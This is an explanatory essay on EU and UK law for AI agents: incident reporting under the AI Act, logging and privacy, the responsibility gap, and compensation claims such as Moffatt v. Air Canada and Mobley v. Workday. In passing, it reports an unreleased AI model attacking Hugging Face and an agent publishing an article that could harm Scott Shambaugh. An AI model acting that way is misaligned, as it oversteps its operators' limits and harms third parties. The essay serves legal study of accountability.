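The dates when Articles 72, 73 and 77 start to apply are uncertain. Legal 500 explains that the EU postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and these articles are in a later chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A provider can therefore argue, probably correctly, that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system whose incidents it must report.

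Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, the provider has to decide what is relevant, so the log of a benefits office's AI agent might omit the payroll records that the agent read. The office may be unable to get even a complete log if the provider runs the software and holds the records, so it should secure access to the logs in its contract.

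Technical standards could supply more detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft covering logging and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, had not reached public consultation by early 2026. The European standards bodies aimed to finish the delayed drafts by the end of 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act has been published, but it covers quality management.

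Article 72 requires the provider to keep checking how its system performs after the sale. Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends doing this with continuous indicators, automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests and training for supervisors, according to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. These measures could still miss discrimination unless the provider chose indicators that compare groups. Where relevant, Article 72 also requires the provider to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the agent that recalculates entitlements.

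### Which incidents someone must report

Under Article 73, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a harm such as death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

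If the benefits agent suspended payments more often for one ethnic group, it could infringe EU equality law, and the provider would have to report the incident. A scheme like Robodebt is harder to classify because its central fault was a calculation that social security law did not permit, and in Europe much of that law is national. The provider would also need to identify a breach of EU law, perhaps of the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

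Once the provider establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, it must report immediately, and generally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Mondaq gives shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or an incident involving critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. If fundamental rights are involved, the market surveillance authority passes the information to the national bodies that protect them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

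Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights might include an equality authority or a data protection authority. If the documentation available to them under Article 77 of the EU AI Act is not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. The test could reveal discrimination that an individual claimant could not prove from her own file.

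The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, with a reporting template. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes one system and one event, whereas some harm builds up through repeated interactions between systems. The criticism also applies to the benefits agent's repeated requests for payslips, none of which would look like an incident by itself.

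The GDPR's 72-hour reporting rule already applies, but only to security breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. A letter sent to an old address would normally count. The office does not have to report the breach if it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the office must report the breach and also tell the people affected. A suspension based on a namesake's salary would probably not count, so the family without income may have no reporting rule to rely on before December 2027.

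Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. TNW notes that the voluntary code for these providers allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting an agent that behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no demonstrated harm.

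Article 55 also applies only if a provider has placed the model on the market. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for stronger duties to share information.

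A reporting deadline can help only after someone knows about the incident. In the Medicare case, weeks passed before OpenAI found the breach, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that time.

### When the log becomes surveillance

Detailed records also create a privacy risk. If the benefits office saved everything its agent read, six months of logs would cover about 365,000 runs and include payslips, addresses and medical letters. One leak could expose far more people than a misdirected letter would. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the records that make an agent accountable can also be a form of surveillance. Their example is a medical agent whose audit trail contains intimate details about patients.

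The log would also show how long each caseworker spent on an approval request and how often she rejected one. This is useful for detecting approval fatigue, but a manager could use it to rank staff, and caseworkers might then approve faster to improve their figures.

Technical measures can reduce the intrusion. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of a tool call's inputs and outputs instead of the contents. The office could later prove that a payroll record was the one the agent had read. But the office cannot recover a salary from a hash, so if someone has since corrected or deleted the original record, the claimant won't know what the agent saw. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists other options, including redaction, summaries, and limits on how long an organisation keeps records.

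Jenkins and colleagues recommend separate layers of records with different access rights. They would judge a logging system on whether developers, regulators, courts and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The benefits office could keep a short record of each of the 2,000 checks and full details only for the 100 suspensions. A caseworker could open the details of her own cases, and managers could see only totals.

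Notice and anonymity also help, but they suit some settings better than others. In the study by Faas and colleagues, students knew that tutors would review their conversations, could opt out, and were anonymous in the review. The office can tell claimants about the logs, but a claimant who wants a wrongful suspension reversed needs a record that identifies her.

The privacy objection therefore supports restricting what a log contains and who can read it, but it is a poor reason to leave an agent's harmful actions unrecorded. Without a log, the office would still have read the claimant's payroll records, and she would have lacked her best evidence of the mistake.

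Six months could be too short a time to keep the records if someone receives a repayment demand years later, as many people did under Robodebt. But the GDPR forbids the office to keep everyone's details just in case they are needed. The office could keep the full record of each suspension until the deadline for challenging it has passed, and delete the details of uneventful checks much sooner.

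## Who is responsible and what an affected person can do

A good log can prove that the benefits agent stopped a woman's payment because it confused her with someone of the same name, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the mistake or who should pay for the consequences of her missed rent. Nobody at the office chose to stop her payment, and the provider had never heard of her. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody is responsible in such cases. In law, an organisation is usually responsible, but affected people often lack the evidence to hold it to account, or no claim covers their loss.

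### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, it is usually clear who was in control. If someone burns down their house with a candle that works normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Control is harder to assign when a machine learns, because it changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and nobody else controlled it either.

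Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap". He does not think a human expert could close this gap by checking every result, because people use these machines where no expert is available. Likewise, no expert is available to check the results of an agent that works at night while the office is empty.

But the gap covers only harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Although nobody could have predicted that the benefits agent would confuse this particular woman with her namesake, anyone who connects an agent to a payroll database can predict that it will sometimes confuse people with the same name, and can make it check dates of birth as well. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning about its dangers.

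Someone has to answer for a harm even when no one is to blame for it, according to Kiener in *AI and Responsibility*. He gives the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as none of his business. The child's parents can ask him what happened and what care he took, and he owes them a reply. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

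The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that a blameless accident gives the driver no reason to drive differently in future. Baum and colleagues reply that although the driver could not prevent this accident, he could have taken precautions against accidents in general earlier. A manager who starts an AI agent is in a similar position. She can't consider each of the 24,000 steps it takes a night, but she chose its permissions and decided how often someone would inspect its work.

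Baum and colleagues also set out who must answer for each kind of failure. If the benefits office wrote a careless rule or never read the logs, it is to blame. If its instructions were sound but the software could not carry them out, the provider must answer for the failure. If both did their work properly and the agent still harmed someone, the office is not to blame but owes that person an explanation. The person keeps the right to an explanation even if the office cannot reconstruct what the agent did. The account does not cover harm that several agents cause together.

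This is a convincing reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, though Kiener presents it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. It does little for someone who needs money, such as the claimant, who would still have to pay the overdraft charge after receiving an apology. Baum and colleagues leave open who must compensate whom.

Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. Engineers, testers, managers and caseworkers may all have contributed to a wrongful suspension, and each is fully answerable, because responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Nobody can question them all, but it would be arbitrary to pick one. The GDPR has a practical solution for compensation. If several organisations are responsible for damage from the same data processing, the claimant can demand the whole amount from any of them, and that organisation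 can then recover a share from the others.

### When the overseer takes the blame

When an organisation could blame many people, it may choose the one who was closest to the machine. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

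In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the inattention that sets in when a car nearly always drives correctly.

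The legal scholar Melanie Fink has raised a similar concern about the overseers that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor among the threats that organisations should manage when using agents.

The benefits office could fairly blame a reviewer who had 14 seconds for each check only if it showed that her screen revealed the mistake, that she had time to read it and that she could have stopped the suspension. Kiener distinguishes between answering and being blamed. It is reasonable to ask the reviewer what she did without blaming her, and if she replies that she had 14 seconds, the next question is for the manager who set her workload.

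The AI Act and the GDPR place their main duties on organisations, so a claimant does not normally need to pursue the reviewer. The office could still discipline her, and a public inquiry could name her.

### Why autonomy does not excuse the deployer

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, owe anyone a duty or appear in court. The AEPD treats an agent as one of the means a controller uses to process personal data. The benefits office decided to check incomes and to use an agent to do so, so the office remains the controller no matter how many of the steps the agent plans.

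Air Canada tried to argue otherwise in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the website stated that this discount was not available after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

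Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him wrong information, that he had reasonably relied on that information and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

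The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually favourable to Moffatt, who knew that he was using a chatbot and had kept a screenshot of its answer. The benefits claimant, by contrast, never talks to the agent that stops her payment, and the office holds all the records.

A deployer can't pass responsibility to its agent, but a contract can shift the cost between the deployer and the provider. Suppose the wrongful suspensions cost each of the 409 households €1,000, a total of €409,000. The fault lies in the provider's payroll tool, but the contract limits the provider's liability to €50,000. The claimants can still sue the office, because they never agreed to the contract, and the office will have to pay at least €359,000 itself. A small letting agency in the same position might go bankrupt before paying anyone.

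In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have less money and are not in the best position to identify risks. Its inquiry took more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten hearings. The committee also found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them, so some people harmed by AI get no redress.

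Experts told the committee that Britain's "deregulatory" approach to AI would fail to protect people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. A witness whose evidence the UK Parliament published was less worried, and said that existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply to AI as they do to any other statistical method. Those laws do apply, but they don't help a person who cannot find out that someone has violated their rights.

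In a report published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The government had two months to respond. The committee's central principle, that responsibility should lie with whoever can best prevent the harm, would sometimes make deployers responsible. Although only the provider can repair the payroll tool, the office alone can decide whether a suspension takes effect before a caseworker has read the file.

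### The route to a remedy

The claimant first has to learn that software was involved. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation, without offering proof, what data it holds about them and whether it makes solely automated decisions. The organisation normally has a month to reply. But people ask only if they suspect something. Workday, an American company, sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. One woman who is suing it says that some of her rejections wrongly claimed she lacked a minimum requirement, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. An ordinary rejection would have given her no sign that software was involved. The benefits claimant's namesake, whose payroll records the agent also read, has no reason to ask.

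Next, she needs an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act will require the office to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty will apply if the office made the decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, in any area except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

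Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a caseworker made the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone whose benefits were suspended by a solely automated decision would rely on the GDPR instead. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply, and the reply may not identify the mistake. For example, "Your reported income exceeded the limit" describes the main element of the decision but doesn't reveal that the income belonged to someone else. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the right probably has little effect before December 2027.

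She can then contest the suspension by asking for human intervention under the GDPR or through an ordinary benefits appeal. She has to show that the office relied on the wrong income. If the explanation names the employer, a letter from that employer may be enough. If it doesn't, she has to prove that she doesn't work for an employer she can't identify. The deadline is often short. In Germany, people generally have one month to object to an official decision. In many systems she can ask a court to restore the payment in the meantime, though she may have to show that the matter is urgent. If she succeeds, the office corrects her file, but the agent may continue to make the same mistake with other people.

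A complaint to a regulator can address the wider problem. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if she has suffered no harm herself. A charity that sees the same mistake in 20 cases could therefore complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle a complainant to a decision on her case. Her position is stronger under the GDPR, because she can go to court if the data protection authority doesn't deal with her complaint or tell her within three months how it is progressing. Neither authority can award her damages under these laws, and investigations can take years, as they did for the French drivers who complained about Uber.

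To get compensation, an affected person usually has to sue and prove both what she lost and that the unlawful act caused the loss. Courts often ask whether she would have suffered the loss "but for" that act. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a legal statement keeps this test for AI, even though the reasons for a system's output may be impossible to discover. The benefits claimant can pass the test if the log shows the wrong payroll record, because her payment would have continued without it. Causation is much harder to prove for a job applicant whom an agent ranked 40th. Even if she proves that the agent marked her down for her age, a fair ranking might have put her only 12th, and she still would not have got the job.

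### Which claim covers which loss

In the EU, the available claims differ in whom she can sue and what she can recover.

| Claim | Defendant | What she must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection damages, GDPR Article 82 | A controller or processor | A breach of the GDPR, damage and a link between them | No claim without a data protection breach |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Usually the manufacturer, which can be a software developer | A defect, damage and a link between them | Excludes discrimination and pure economic loss |
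| Equality law | The employer or other body that the law covers | Facts that suggest discrimination | Covers only protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin |
| National liability law | Whoever acted carelessly or unlawfully | Usually fault, damage and a link between them | Varies between countries |

The GDPR claim suits the benefits claimant best. The office used inaccurate data about her, and she can claim for both her overdraft charge and her distress. The Court of Justice has held that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. Once she has proved the breach and the damage it caused, the office can escape liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. But the award may be small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be enough for someone who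 lost control of their data in a Facebook leak.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If her case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

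These rules suit AI agents, but they don't cover the harm in most of the cases discussed here. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A family that loses three weeks' income has no claim unless the stress makes someone ill, because the loss is purely economic. A rejected job applicant can't use the directive to claim for discrimination either. The British rules are narrower still. Stevens & Bolton notes that strict product liability applies there only if the AI is part of a physical product.

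In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill some of these gaps. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, including those over discrimination. If the defendant had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, so the directive would have helped them with evidence more than it would have changed who was liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

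### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California is testing whether job applicants can sue the company that sells screening software and not just the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He said employers using its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. Workday told ITPro that the claims are false, that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

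In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' "agent", the legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the ruling relied heavily on how far employers had left it to the software to reject and advance candidates. On this reasoning, a vendor is easier to sue when its software acts more autonomously, and the employer remains liable too.

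Mobley now relies mainly on "disparate impact", which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age claim by opting in. The group may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more now.

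Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin allowed the claims, and on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also let the claims under California law proceed, even for people who applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs say Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Another surviving claim is that the software used gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability or illness.

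None of this means that the software discriminated. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a court deciding a motion to dismiss considers only whether there would be a valid claim if everything in the complaint were true. More than three years after Mobley sued, the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

Getting evidence may be the hardest part for the plaintiffs. On 1 June 2026 the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. The plaintiffs may be able to run their own analysis of who was rejected, but the company's tests could have answered the central question directly. The ruling gives other companies a reason to arrange their bias tests through lawyers. The plaintiffs also depend on their own lawyers, who the judge said in January had been "asleep at the wheel".

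### Proposals for reform

Under strict liability, whoever operates an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI, with limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other serious harm that leads to economic loss or property damage. The argument for strict liability is strongest where the agent's mistake is easy to recognise, such as a wrongful suspension or a letter to the wrong address. The operator chose to let the agent act unattended and saves money by doing so. If the office had to pay each of the 409 households an average of €200 for further losses, two weeks of errors would cost it about €82,000, and paying a caseworker to approve suspensions in advance might then be worthwhile.

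Strict liability works less well for an applicant whom an agent ranked too low, because a court would first have to decide what the correct ranking was. She would also have to prove that the agent caused her loss. Strict liability might also lead operators to give up useful agents, though a rule limited to harmful actions such as suspensions, account closures and disclosures would leave them free to automate approvals.

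Compulsory insurance would help people harmed by an AI system when whoever is liable cannot pay. A government can afford compensation without insurance, but a four-person letting agency or someone who runs an agent at home may not be able to. Under the EU's car insurance rules, each country also has a body that compensates people injured by unidentified drivers. A similar fund could have helped Scott Shambaugh if he had lost work because of the agent's article, since the agent's operator stayed anonymous.

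Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few reliable records exist for AI agents. Many customers may also use the same model, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Compulsory insurance would be easier to introduce first for a few dangerous uses than for every agent at once.

Reversing the burden of proof would most directly address the obstacle affected people face, which is that the deployer usually holds the evidence. EU equality law already partly does this. Once a person establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Legislators could add a similar rule for unattended agents, so that if the deployer cannot produce the record of a run, the court presumes the claimant's account is correct. An honest organisation might sometimes lose a case because its records were poor, but it could avoid this by keeping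 the logs it needs anyway. Courts would also need the power to order disclosure, and legislators would have to decide whether a company could withhold its bias tests as legal advice.

Collective actions let people share the cost of lawyers and experts, and they can reveal a pattern that no single file shows. The EU's Representative Actions Directive allows approved organisations to sue over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act, but it only protects consumers against businesses. A benefits claimant would have to rely on other rules, which vary between countries. If each of the 409 households received €100, the total of €40,900 might not cover expert evidence about the agent. The most valuable result for these households could be a court order that stops further suspensions until the office has repaired the payroll search.
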